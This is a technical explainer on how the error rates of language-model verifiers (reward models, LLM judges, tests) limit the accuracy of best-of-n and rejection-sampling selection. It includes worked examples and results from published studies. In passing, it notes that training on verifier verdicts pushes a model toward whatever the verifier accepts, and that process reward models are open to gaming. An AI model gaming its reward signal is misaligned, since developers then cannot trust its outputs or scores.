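# How verifier strength affects the selection of language-model reasoning and the acceptance of wrong answers

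## What is a verifier, and what does it mean for one to be strong?

In research on large language models, a verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed solution without access to the correct answer. It may be a set of software tests, a model that outputs a number, or another language model that reads the solution and comments on it. Because a language model's output is partly random, twenty attempts at the same problem may produce twenty different solutions, some right and some wrong, and a verifier can choose which one the user sees. Developers also use a verifier's verdicts as the reward in training, which pushes the model to write more of whatever the verifier accepts.

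The generator is the model that writes the solutions. Each solution, called a candidate, consists of a reasoning trace (the written steps) and a final answer.

### From one problem to a submitted answer

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. The task is to work out how much he saves. The bundle costs 16 dollars, so all three services cost 26 dollars and he saves 34 dollars a month.

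Suppose a generator writes three candidates. One follows these steps and answers 34. Another leaves out the discount and answers 30. A third ignores the word "each", prices the bundle at 8 dollars and answers 42. The third is a real case, which *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) prints with the scores two verifiers gave it. A conventional reward model, which reads a solution and returns a number between 0 and 1, scored it 0.999. A verifier that wrote out its own check of each step calculated 16 dollars for the bundle and scored it 0.0015.

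Under best-of-n selection, a system draws n candidates and submits the one with the highest score. With the conventional reward model in charge, the correct answer would have to score above 0.999 to win, so the user most likely reads 42. With the step-by-step verifier, 42 is all but out of the running. The generator's work is identical in both cases. (Zhang and colleagues chose the example to show what their method can catch, so it gives no idea of how often either verifier errs.)

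### Kinds of verifier

Some verifiers check whether a solution follows fixed rules, while others predict whether it is correct. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed logical rules. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) credits symbolic verifiers of this general kind with "formal guarantees". The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so if somebody mistranslated the original problem, a flawless proof can establish the wrong thing.

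Unit tests also check correctness rather than predict it, but only on the inputs someone chose. They run a candidate program and compare its output with the expected output, so a wrong program passes if it fails only on other inputs. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses three sets of tests as verifiers of different strength for the programming problems of LiveCodeBench: the public tests, the private tests, and the two combined. It also counts a program as correct if it passes the combined set, so an error that neither set exposes would go uncounted.

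Learned verifiers are models that predict whether a candidate is correct. An outcome reward model scores the whole candidate, and a process reward model scores each step. A generative verifier reasons in text about the candidate before giving a verdict. An existing model that is prompted to do this, without being trained for it, is called an LLM judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a process reward model's feedback, however detailed, is still a model's judgement, opaque and open to gaming in a way that a programmed check is not. All of these learned verifiers can accept wrong answers, and such errors are not rare. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges.

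The learned kinds were developed roughly in that order. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and a method that later work repeatedly drew on. They had a generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For a new problem, they generated 100 candidates and submitted the one the verifier scored highest. On the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

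Cobbe and colleagues themselves pointed out that flawed reasoning can reach the right number, so labels of that kind can mark a flawed solution as correct. For example, a candidate that discounts Netflix and Hulu but charges Disney Plus in full also arrives at a saving of 34 dollars. One remedy is to label the steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces this line of work from PRM800K, a 2023 dataset in which human annotators labelled the steps, to cheaper substitutes such as estimating a step's quality from how often continuations of it end in the correct answer. *LeanPRM* takes its step labels from Lean and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary prose. Even with step labels, a verifier can err in several ways. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which studies verifiers that must name the first incorrect step, distinguishes between passing a flawed solution, faulting a sound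 one, and detecting an error but blaming the wrong step.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers to write a critique of a solution and then answer whether it is correct. The score is the probability that the verifier assigns to the word "Yes", averaged over 32 critiques. When such a verifier chose among solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. But writing critiques takes computation, and *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) finds that verifiers that only return a score are more practical under realistic budgets.

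### Counting the errors

When researchers know the right answers, they can check the verifier's verdict on every candidate. "Correct" nearly always means that the final answer matches the reference, regardless of the reasoning steps. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) sets out the usual four counts: correct candidates accepted or rejected, and wrong candidates accepted or rejected. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Some papers instead give the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the FPR. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

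The FPR is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For example, a hypothetical verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% might check 100 candidates for each of three problems that differ in pass rate, the probability that a single sample from the generator is correct.

| Pass rate | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Precision | Wrong share of accepted |
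|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 82% | 18% |
| 10% | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 33% | 67% |

The FPR is 20% in every row. The wrong share among accepted answers runs from 5% to 67%, because on the hard problem there are so many more wrong candidates to let through. Anyone who reads "false positive rate of 20%" as "one accepted answer in five is wrong" will be far too trusting exactly where the generator is weakest. With p for the pass rate, Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

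precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The calculation is quicker by hand with odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 here. At a pass rate of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 4.5 to 9, a probability of one in three.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus pass rate. This is the expected improvement from rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates until the verifier accepts one. The gains in the table are about 15, 32 and 23 points. The gain is larger for the hard problem than for the easy one, but two in three accepted answers to the hard problem are still wrong.

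The table holds the verifier's rates fixed to isolate the arithmetic, but a real verifier's rates can vary. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* treats TPR and FPR as properties of the verifier alone, whereas Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, define both for a given generator and a given problem. The second approach is safer because an FPR is an average over particular wrong answers, and another generator may write wrong answers that are harder to spot.

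Precision also depends on how researchers build the test set. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give each verifier four correct and four wrong candidates per problem where possible. This is a sensible way to estimate TPR and FPR, but precision measured on such a set would reflect a generator that is right half the time. To measure what filtering adds, they use the generator's full pool of 64 samples.

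Coverage, the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct, does not depend on the verifier. For a single problem with independent samples it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so ten draws on the hard problem above give 65%. Averaging pass rates across problems before applying the formula greatly overestimates coverage. Iyengar's example is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Individual problems' measured pass rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Coverage is only an upper limit on the accuracy of a system that submits one answer, because the verifier still has to pick a correct candidate.

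### Scores and thresholds

When a verifier returns a score, its user has to choose a threshold for accepting candidates. Each threshold gives a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR), and plotting TPR against FPR for all thresholds produces the verifier's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A threshold of zero accepts everything, so both rates are 100% and the point is in the top right corner. A higher threshold moves the point down and to the left. The curve rises above the diagonal if raising the threshold rejects wrong candidates faster than correct ones, and stays on the diagonal if the score is unrelated to correctness.

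In the earlier problem with a pass rate of 10%, suppose we raise the threshold until the verifier accepts 6 of the 10 correct candidates and 3 of the 90 wrong ones. The TPR falls from 90% to 60% and the FPR from 20% to about 3%, while precision doubles from one third to two thirds. But the verifier now accepts 9 candidates in a hundred rather than 27, so rejection sampling takes an average of about 11 draws instead of about 4.

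A stricter threshold does not always improve precision. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy under rejection sampling keeps improving with strictness if the ROC curve is strictly concave, meaning that it gets steadily flatter from left to right, but a real verifier's curve may not have this shape. For example, almost any threshold keeps the answer of 42, which scored 0.999, while each increase may reject correct candidates with lower scores.

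Choosing the threshold requires labelled examples. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) sets the threshold so that a reward model accepts a chosen share of the wrong samples in a calibration set, then measures both acceptance rates again on problems outside that set.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) interprets this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the verifier ranks candidates no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every correct candidate above every wrong one.

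AUROC can overstate how well a verifier selects answers when researchers pool candidates from many problems. A verifier that simply gives high scores to easy problems will rank many correct candidates above wrong ones, but this doesn't help it choose between two candidates for the same problem. Iyengar measures the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, where AUROC is 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within a task. A good average can also come mostly from easy problems. *Give Up to Get More* guards against this by reporting AUROC separately for hard problems, those with a pass rate below 0.2.

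The area under the curve also doesn't show where the errors lie. Best-of-n with many candidates depends on the very top of the score range. Dorner and colleagues show two verifiers that perform alike on a GSM8K question when there are few samples but diverge as the number grows.

### Two meanings of "strong"

*Test-Time Self-Play* calls a verifier strong if it rejects a large fraction of wrong programs. Besides its test suites, it builds artificial verifiers that reject roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of the wrong programs in a calibration set, starting from one that accepts everything. This definition covers only half of the ability to tell right candidates from wrong ones, because it leaves out whether the verifier accepts correct programs. Taken literally, it would rate a verifier that rejects everything as the strongest possible.

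*VerifierBench* (2026) tests checking programs that language models wrote for agent tasks. In one batch, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs, depending on the condition, rejected every test case. They caught all the wrong cases but were useless because they also rejected all the correct ones. Measuring how well a verifier discriminates therefore requires both its true positive rate and its true negative rate, or a summary such as balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the two. A verifier that accepts everything and one that rejects everything both have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

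People also call a verifier strong when it is a model capable of solving the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues measure this by prompting the verifier as a generator and recording its pass rate. They note that practitioners often use a leading closed model as the verifier, assuming that a model that can solve problems can also judge answers. This assumption has some basis. The verifier that rejected 42 did so by working out the price of the bundle, and a model that cannot do the sum cannot catch the error that way. But checking can be far easier than solving, as multiplying two primes is far easier than finding them from their product. A test suite, for example, can be an excellent verifier even though it cannot solve the problem.

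Early results suggested that a model's ability to verify solutions can differ from its ability to solve problems. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suspected that their verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics rather than a thorough check. Zhang and colleagues got better selection from small Gemma models trained as verifiers than from the more capable Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted as a judge. Neither comparison isolates the effect of solving ability, because a larger generator also writes more correct candidates, and the Gemma models had training for the task that Gemini lacked. Zhou and colleagues ran fifteen models as both generators and verifiers and found that the two abilities generally rise together, though how closely depends on the difficulty of the problem.

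## How do a verifier's error rates limit the accuracy of the answer selected?

A system that draws n candidates and submits one of them succeeds only if some candidate is correct and the verifier picks a correct one. Coverage measures only the first condition. Iyengar derives a formula for the probability that both conditions hold when the system submits a random choice from the candidates its verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects every candidate, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

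### The success formula

For a given problem, let p be the pass rate, t the verifier's true positive rate, and f its false positive rate. A sample is correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a sample with probability s = tp + f(1 − p).

The verifier rejects all n samples with probability (1 − s)^n, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Any accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, which is just the precision, and choosing at random among several accepted candidates doesn't change that. Multiplying the two gives

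probability of success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success rises towards a/s. With enough samples, the system will almost certainly have an answer to submit, but extra samples don't increase the chance that the submitted answer is right.

Suppose p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Then a = 0.27 and s = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, so the ceiling is 0.27/0.34, or 79%. With four samples, the verifier accepts at least one 81% of the time (1 − 0.66^4), so it selects a correct answer 64% of the time (79% of 81%). The table adds a more lenient verifier and a harder problem, with t = 0.9 throughout.

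| Pass rate and FPR | 1 sample | 4 samples | 16 samples | Ceiling | Coverage at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, f = 0.1 | 27% | 64% | 79% | 79% | 99.7% |
| p = 0.3, f = 0.3 | 27% | 52% | 56% | 56% | 99.7% |
| p = 0.05, f = 0.1 | 4.5% | 15% | 29% | 32% | 56% |

On the hard problem, 64 samples would include at least one correct answer 96% of the time, but the system would submit a correct answer only 32% of the time. Wrong candidates outnumber correct ones 19 to 1, so a verifier that accepts a tenth of the wrong ones accepts about two wrong answers for each correct one.

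Candidates arrive in random order, so submitting the first accepted candidate is equivalent to choosing at random among all the accepted ones, and a system can stop at the first acceptance without losing accuracy. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping early gave about the same success rate with 5 to 25% less computation. Iyengar also uses this equivalence to prove the formula. The same argument covers a pool from several generators, but the result is then an integral instead of a simple product.

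As with coverage, averaging pass rates across a benchmark before applying the formula overstates the average ceiling. If the benchmark had only the two problems in the first and third rows of the table, the average ceiling would be 56%, but the formula gives 66% for their average pass rate of 0.175.

Iyengar also shows that the rate at which a benchmark's accuracy flattens depends on the problems that are easiest to verify. The remaining gain shrinks exponentially with n if the FPR is above some minimum on every problem, but accuracy can keep rising for much longer if the FPR is close to zero on some of them. The second case applies to CodeContests, whose public tests accept no wrong programs on most problems and many on a few.

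The formula is exact only if the candidates for a given problem are independent and have the same chance of being correct and of passing the verifier, though those chances can differ between problems. Iyengar notes that duplicate or near-duplicate answers could bias the predictions, especially when n is large. Separate draws can repeat the same wrong answer without breaking the independence assumption, because f already reflects how common that answer is. But if most wrong candidates for a problem share one answer, f for that problem is close to 0 or 1, depending on whether the verifier accepts that answer. Independence fails when the generator sees its earlier attempts, or when the system removes duplicates before choosing.

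### Why more samples repair false rejections but not false acceptances

If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − tp)^n, which approaches 100% as n grows for any TPR above zero. At a pass rate of 0.3, such a verifier with a TPR of 90% reaches 72% accuracy with four samples. One with a TPR of 45%, which rejects more than half of the correct candidates, needs nine samples to do as well.

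When f is above zero, false rejections can lower the accuracy ceiling as well as increase the number of samples needed. The ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio t/f. In the main example, halving both rates leaves the ceiling at 79%, but reaching it takes more samples. Halving t alone lowers the ceiling to 66%, because the verifier accepts fewer correct candidates and just as many wrong ones. More samples can make up for a verifier that is too strict with all answers, but not for one that rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones.

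Drawing more samples does not fix false acceptances, since each new batch brings correct and wrong acceptances in the same proportion. The developer has to improve that proportion with a better generator, a different threshold or another check. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) adds a check for small language models, which are poor at checking arithmetic. The model writes code to recompute a candidate's calculations, the system discards candidates that fail, and a reward model scores the rest. With this filter and many candidates, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH.

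Kang and colleagues also prove that, when the pass rate is one half and the verifier's TPR stays fixed, rejecting more wrong answers strictly raises best-of-n accuracy for every n of two or more. A real filter will also discard some correct candidates, and the success formula shows when it still raises accuracy. Suppose that, in the main example, a filter keeps 95% of correct candidates and half of the wrong ones, and that its errors are independent of the verifier's. Success with one sample falls from 27% to 26%, but with four samples it rises from 64% to 66%, and the ceiling rises from 79% to 88%.

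### Small numbers of samples

With only a few samples, a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers does almost as well as one that never does. A false acceptance changes the outcome only if the verifier has also accepted a correct candidate that the system would otherwise have submitted, because without one the system would have failed anyway. It is uncommon for two or three samples to include both a wrongly accepted answer and a correct accepted one.

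In the main example, a verifier with the same TPR and no false acceptances would reach 47% with two samples, while the actual verifier reaches 45%. With four samples the figures are 72% and 64%, and with sixteen they are 99% and 79%. Iyengar proves that the gap is at most n × f × (1 − p), the expected number of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. This is why the first two rows of the table start at the same 27%. A small trial can therefore fail to distinguish two verifiers whose ceilings differ by 23 points.

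The result depends on treating a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. In practice, a wrong answer is often worse, which changes how many samples are worth drawing.

False rejections, by contrast, reduce accuracy most when there are few samples. In Iyengar's data, an agent attempts the repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified and a language model judges its patches. With a single attempt per task, submitting only patches that scored at least 0.5 cut the share of tasks resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and there was no second attempt to submit instead. Iyengar's proposed method for choosing thresholds used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

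Submitting one of the candidates even when the verifier rejects them all avoids this loss. In the main example, this raises the success rate with one sample from 27% to 30%, the generator's own pass rate. With four samples, it adds less than one percentage point, because the verifier rarely rejects all four, and when it does, they are nearly always wrong.

### Selecting the top score

Many systems submit the candidate with the highest score instead of choosing at random among the accepted ones. As n grows, the winning score approaches the maximum the verifier gives, so success depends on how many candidates at that level are correct. Iyengar proves that success tends to the precision at the top of the score range, provided that precision has a limit there. That limit can be higher or lower than a/s, which averages over all candidates above the threshold.

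Two hypothetical verifiers illustrate how much outcomes can differ. Both give each of the main example's 100 candidates, 30 correct and 70 wrong, a low, middle or top score.

| Score | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 4 correct, 4 wrong |
| Middle | 18 correct, 6 wrong | 23 correct, 3 wrong |
| Low | 3 correct, 63 wrong | 3 correct, 63 wrong |

If the system accepts both middle and top scores, each verifier accepts 27 correct candidates and 7 wrong ones, so both have the same accuracy ceiling of 79%. Their results differ if the system instead selects the candidate with the top score and breaks ties at random.

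| Samples | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 67% | 62% |
| 16 | 87% | 60% |
| 64 | 90% | 50% |

Verifier B rules out most wrong answers but gives its highest scores to a few of them. Those wrong answers rarely appear among four samples. Among 64, at least one candidate almost always gets a top score, and half of the candidates with top scores are wrong. Drawing more samples therefore makes the selected answer less likely to be correct, which the fixed-threshold formula never predicts.

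Iyengar finds mixed results for choosing the top-scoring answer with real verifiers. On MATH-500, taking the top score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, gives 86 to 93% accuracy, while choosing among answers that LLM judges accept gives about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver's top score reaches only about 43%, while a single call to a judge reaches 46 to 49%. These comparisons change both the verifier and the selection rule, so they can't show which caused the difference. The SWE-bench experiment is a cleaner comparison because the same judge supplies all the scores. In that experiment, submitting the top-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold once the agent had two or more attempts.

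### What the ROC curve adds

The ROC curve contains all the information about the verifier that these calculations need. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given problem, accuracy under best-of-n depends only on the pass rate and the shape of this curve. For n of at least two,

accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) × ∫ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

F is the false positive rate, integrated from 0 to 1, and T(F) is the true positive rate at the same threshold. ψ(F) is the probability that a random candidate scores below that threshold. The integral therefore averages the probability that the other n − 1 candidates all score lower than a wrong candidate, over all the scores that wrong candidate might get. Multiplying by n(1 − p) gives the probability that a wrong candidate is selected, and subtracting that from 1 gives the accuracy. For a perfect verifier, the accuracy equals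 coverage.

With two samples, accuracy depends only on the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and on p, and equals p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC. Both candidates are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). In the second case, the verifier ranks the correct candidate first with probability equal to its AUROC. Verifiers A and B have AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.88, which give accuracies of 47% and 46%.

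With many samples, ψ is raised to a high power, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the region near F = 0, the bottom left corner of the curve. If the curve starts at the origin, accuracy approaches the value given by Bayes' rule with the slope there in place of TPR/FPR. For verifier A the slope is 21 (30% of the correct candidates against 1.4% of the wrong ones), which raises the odds of a correct answer from 3 to 7 to 9 to 1. For verifier B the slope is about 2.3, which makes the odds even. If some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

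Iyengar states this same top-score limit in terms of score distributions. Dorner and colleagues show that rejection sampling also approaches it as the threshold becomes stricter. Neither procedure can correct for a verifier that gives its highest scores to wrong answers.

With a finite number of samples, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-n for the same average number of samples, provided the ROC curve is concave. For example, with a perfect verifier and a pass rate of 0.3, rejection sampling draws 3.3 candidates on average and always ends with a correct one. Best-of-4 draws four every time, even when the first is correct, and succeeds 76% of the time. In practice, rejection sampling is harder to run in parallel, and the user controls the number of draws only indirectly, through the threshold.

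Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on a few individual questions by sampling 1,000 answers to each. The predicted accuracies were within one percentage point of the simulated ones, even where the relative error was noticeable. But they used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the ROC curve and to run the simulation, so the agreement confirms the mathematics more than the theory's ability to predict new results. On the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, rejection sampling was more accurate at low sampling budgets and the gap closed at higher ones, as the theory predicts for single questions.

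A verifier's best-of-n accuracy at small n doesn't determine the accuracy it approaches as n grows. For any verifier whose eventual accuracy is below 100%, Dorner and colleagues construct two others that match its results as closely as desired up to any chosen n, after which one falls to zero accuracy and the other rises to 100%. Requiring a concave ROC curve rules out the fall but still allows perfect accuracy. These are mathematical constructions, and real verifiers may well behave better, but a milder version of the effect appears on the full GSM8K test set. With a small Qwen3 model as generator, verifiers of 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at low budgets and differed only at higher ones.

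Measuring the verifier's errors directly can avoid this problem. Iyengar estimates them from a pilot of 32 labelled samples per problem and predicts success for up to 8,192 samples. The average error was 1.9 percentage points, against 7.6 for a power law fitted to the pilot's accuracy. That comparison used a simulated verifier, which suits the formula. With real software tests the advantage shrank to about half a point, and for top-score selection on SWE-bench the power law was more accurate. This is unsurprising, since a pilot contains few candidates with the very highest scores. Iyengar's prediction used the observed highest scores and was 5 points too high. Assuming a normal distribution for those scores instead made it 7 points too low.

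*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* adds a limit on how far the submitted answers may depart from the generator's usual output. The paper calls this limit "coverage", which here does not mean the chance of drawing a correct candidate. Resampling until the verifier accepts makes each answer it accepts 1/s times as likely as before, or 2.9 times in the main example. If the limit rules out an increase that large, the system must sometimes submit an answer the verifier rejected.

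The paper measures the shortfall from the best accuracy the limit allows. As a strict limit is loosened, the shortfall first grows, because a perfect verifier could gain more accuracy from the extra freedom than an imperfect one. It then levels off, in the main example at 21 points below perfect accuracy, which is the same 79% ceiling. The simpler formula is enough for anyone who only wants correct answers and has no reason to stay close to the generator.

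### The gap between coverage and selection on MATH

The largest measured gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers comes from a small open model. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, or all but two of the problems. The paper selected answers by majority voting and with reward models, and the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, using the same samples, puts majority voting near 43%, a difference of about two problems.

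Majority voting selects the most common final answer. With enough samples, that is the answer the generator is most likely to give, so accuracy levels off at the share of problems for which its most likely answer is correct. Coverage, by contrast, counts a problem as solved even if only one of 10,000 attempts is correct.

A verifier that accepts or rejects individual answers would also struggle when correct answers are rare. Suppose the generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With 10,000 samples, coverage (the chance that at least one sample is correct) is practically 100%. A verifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% accepts about nine correct answers and 999 wrong ones, so a random accepted answer is correct less than 1% of the time. To raise that chance to 50%, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 1,100 wrong answers. Most of the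 coverage gained at large sample counts comes from problems like this, where even a good verifier is of little use.

Software tests can sometimes be that reliable. Brown and colleagues raised the share of SWE-bench Lite issues solved by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. They counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the project's unit tests. Because these tests were both the verifier and the definition of a correct answer, the FPR was necessarily zero. If a developer's own tests accepted every correct fix but missed some bugs, at least 56% of issues would appear solved, but some accepted fixes would be wrong.

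## How do problem difficulty and the verifier's own ability change its verdicts?

The success formula takes the verifier's true and false positive rates for a problem as given. These rates vary between problems, and a verifier that does well on easy problems may do much worse on hard ones, where the generator most needs help. Zhou and colleagues measured how the rates change with the difficulty of the problem and the verifier's own ability to solve it.

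### Fifteen models in both roles

Fifteen models each served as both generator and verifier on problems from three domains. Fourteen were open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Domain | Problems | Source | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,347 | Eight test sets, from GSM8K to the AIME competition | Open-ended |
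| Knowledge | 1,196 | MMLU-Pro, college-level questions in 14 disciplines | Choice of ten |
| Language reasoning | 901 | ReClor, FOLIO and GPQA Diamond | Choice of three or four |

Each of the 15 models wrote 64 solutions to every problem. A problem's difficulty score is the average of the models' pass rates, so a high score means an easy problem. Averaging keeps the score from depending too heavily on one model, though a stronger set of models would give the same problems higher scores.

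The verifiers then judged a balanced sample of eight solutions from each set of 64, one at a time, and explained each verdict.

### More false rejections on harder problems

When Zhou and colleagues divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, the true positive rate (TPR) rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest. This held in all three domains and across model families. The TPR also varied less among easy problems. The false positive rate (FPR) showed no steady trend.

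When the TPR falls on hard problems, precision drops further than a calculation with fixed rates suggests. In the earlier hypothetical problem with a pass rate of 10%, a verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% reaches a precision of 33%. If its TPR on such a problem is really 60%, it accepts 6 correct candidates and 18 wrong ones out of a hundred, and precision drops to 25%. Drawing more samples can't recover the loss, as with any fall in the TPR alone.

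The mix of generators also changes with difficulty. Correct solutions to the hardest problems come mostly from strong generators, and verifiers accept those slightly more readily, so the true effect of difficulty on TPR may be larger than the measured one. Wrong solutions to the easiest problems come mostly from weak generators, whose errors are easier to detect, so FPR could appear flat even if difficulty itself lowers it.

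The flat FPR may also be specific to models that write short explanations. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, which write a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. These models' TPR followed the same pattern, but their FPR fell as problems became easier in all three domains. Developers now often use reasoning models as verifiers, so the TPR result is safer to generalize. That result also held for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model tested only on mathematics, and for two other verification prompts, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem first.

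Someone using a verifier in practice won't know a problem's pass rate. As a substitute, Zhou and colleagues drew eight answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured how much they disagreed. If the share of samples giving the j-th distinct answer is p_j, the estimate is

difficulty = −Σ p_j log p_j / log 8

The difficulty estimate is 0 if all eight of the small model's answers agree and 1 if all eight differ. The TPR trend persisted when this estimate replaced the true pass rates. However, a problem would look easy if the small model gave the same wrong answer all eight times.

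### Comparing a candidate with the verifier's own answer

In one of the false rejections that Zhou and colleagues print, GPT-4o, as the verifier, rejected a small Qwen model's correct answer to a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Two of the six balls Bob chooses from have the colour Alice moved, so the bags end up alike with probability 2/6, or one third. GPT-4o also counted two favourable outcomes out of six, but gave the probability as one fifth.

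Zhou and colleagues argue that this is a common pattern. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the candidate answer with their own, which is more often wrong on hard problems. To test this at scale, they had GPT-4.1-mini mark which of GPT-4o's explanations contained a flawed attempt to solve the problem. The share of false rejections with such an attempt rose with difficulty, reaching 39.1% on hard problems.

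That leaves about 60% of false rejections on hard problems with no detected mistake of this kind. Some of these may not be errors, because rejecting a lucky answer for its flawed reasoning still counts as a false rejection. Lucky answers should be more common on hard multiple-choice questions, where a guess is right a quarter or a third of the time. GPT-4.1-mini may also have misclassified some explanations, and a mistake in an explanation need not have caused the rejection.

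A small model of the comparison strategy shows why difficulty would affect the TPR so much more than the FPR. Let q be the probability that the verifier solves the problem, and m the probability that, when it fails, its wrong answer matches the wrong candidate in front of it. A verifier that does nothing but compare final answers then has

TPR = q and FPR = (1 − q) × m

Two wrong answers to an open-ended mathematics problem seldom match. If they match 10% of the time (m = 0.1), lowering the verifier's chance of solving the problem (q) from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the true positive rate (TPR) from 90% to 30%, but raises the false positive rate (FPR) only from 1% to 7%. Even when the verifier's own answer is wrong, it still rejects most wrong candidates because their answers differ from its own.

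Real verifiers accept far more wrong answers to mathematics problems than this model predicts, particularly from strong generators, so they can't be relying on comparison alone. In an independent test, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025, *Do Before You Judge*) had 11 models judge answers from three generally weaker models on 21 tasks, and recorded whether each judge could answer each question itself. The judges did much better on questions they could answer. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, was 89% on those questions and 33% on the rest.

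Most of that gap came from the candidate answers. When a judge can't solve a question, the other models' answers are usually wrong too, and judges are better at recognizing correct answers than wrong ones. All 11 judges accepted more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the candidate was correct, solving a question was only weakly correlated with judging it accurately. The correlation rose by 0.35 on average when they gave each judge its own answer as a reference. Having to compare against its own answer ties a judge's verdicts to that answer, so under an ordinary prompt many verdicts must come from something else, such as how plausible the candidate's steps seem.

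A verifier that compares a candidate's answer with its own can also do worse than chance. On the hard language-reasoning problems, balanced accuracy (the mean of the TPR and the true negative rate) fell below 50%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the small number of options. If a verifier always picks a wrong option on a three-option question, it never accepts a correct candidate, and it rejects a wrong candidate only when that candidate gives the other wrong option. This happens half the time if wrong choices are spread evenly, so balanced accuracy is the mean of 0% and 50%, or 25%.

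If a question has k options and wrong choices are spread evenly, m is 1/(k − 1), and the formulas above give a balanced accuracy below 50% exactly when q is below 1/k, the success rate of random guessing. Problems in the hard group have average pass rates between 0.1 and 0.3. These rates are worse than guessing on a three-way question but at least as good as guessing on the ten-way questions in the knowledge domain, where balanced accuracy did not fall below chance.

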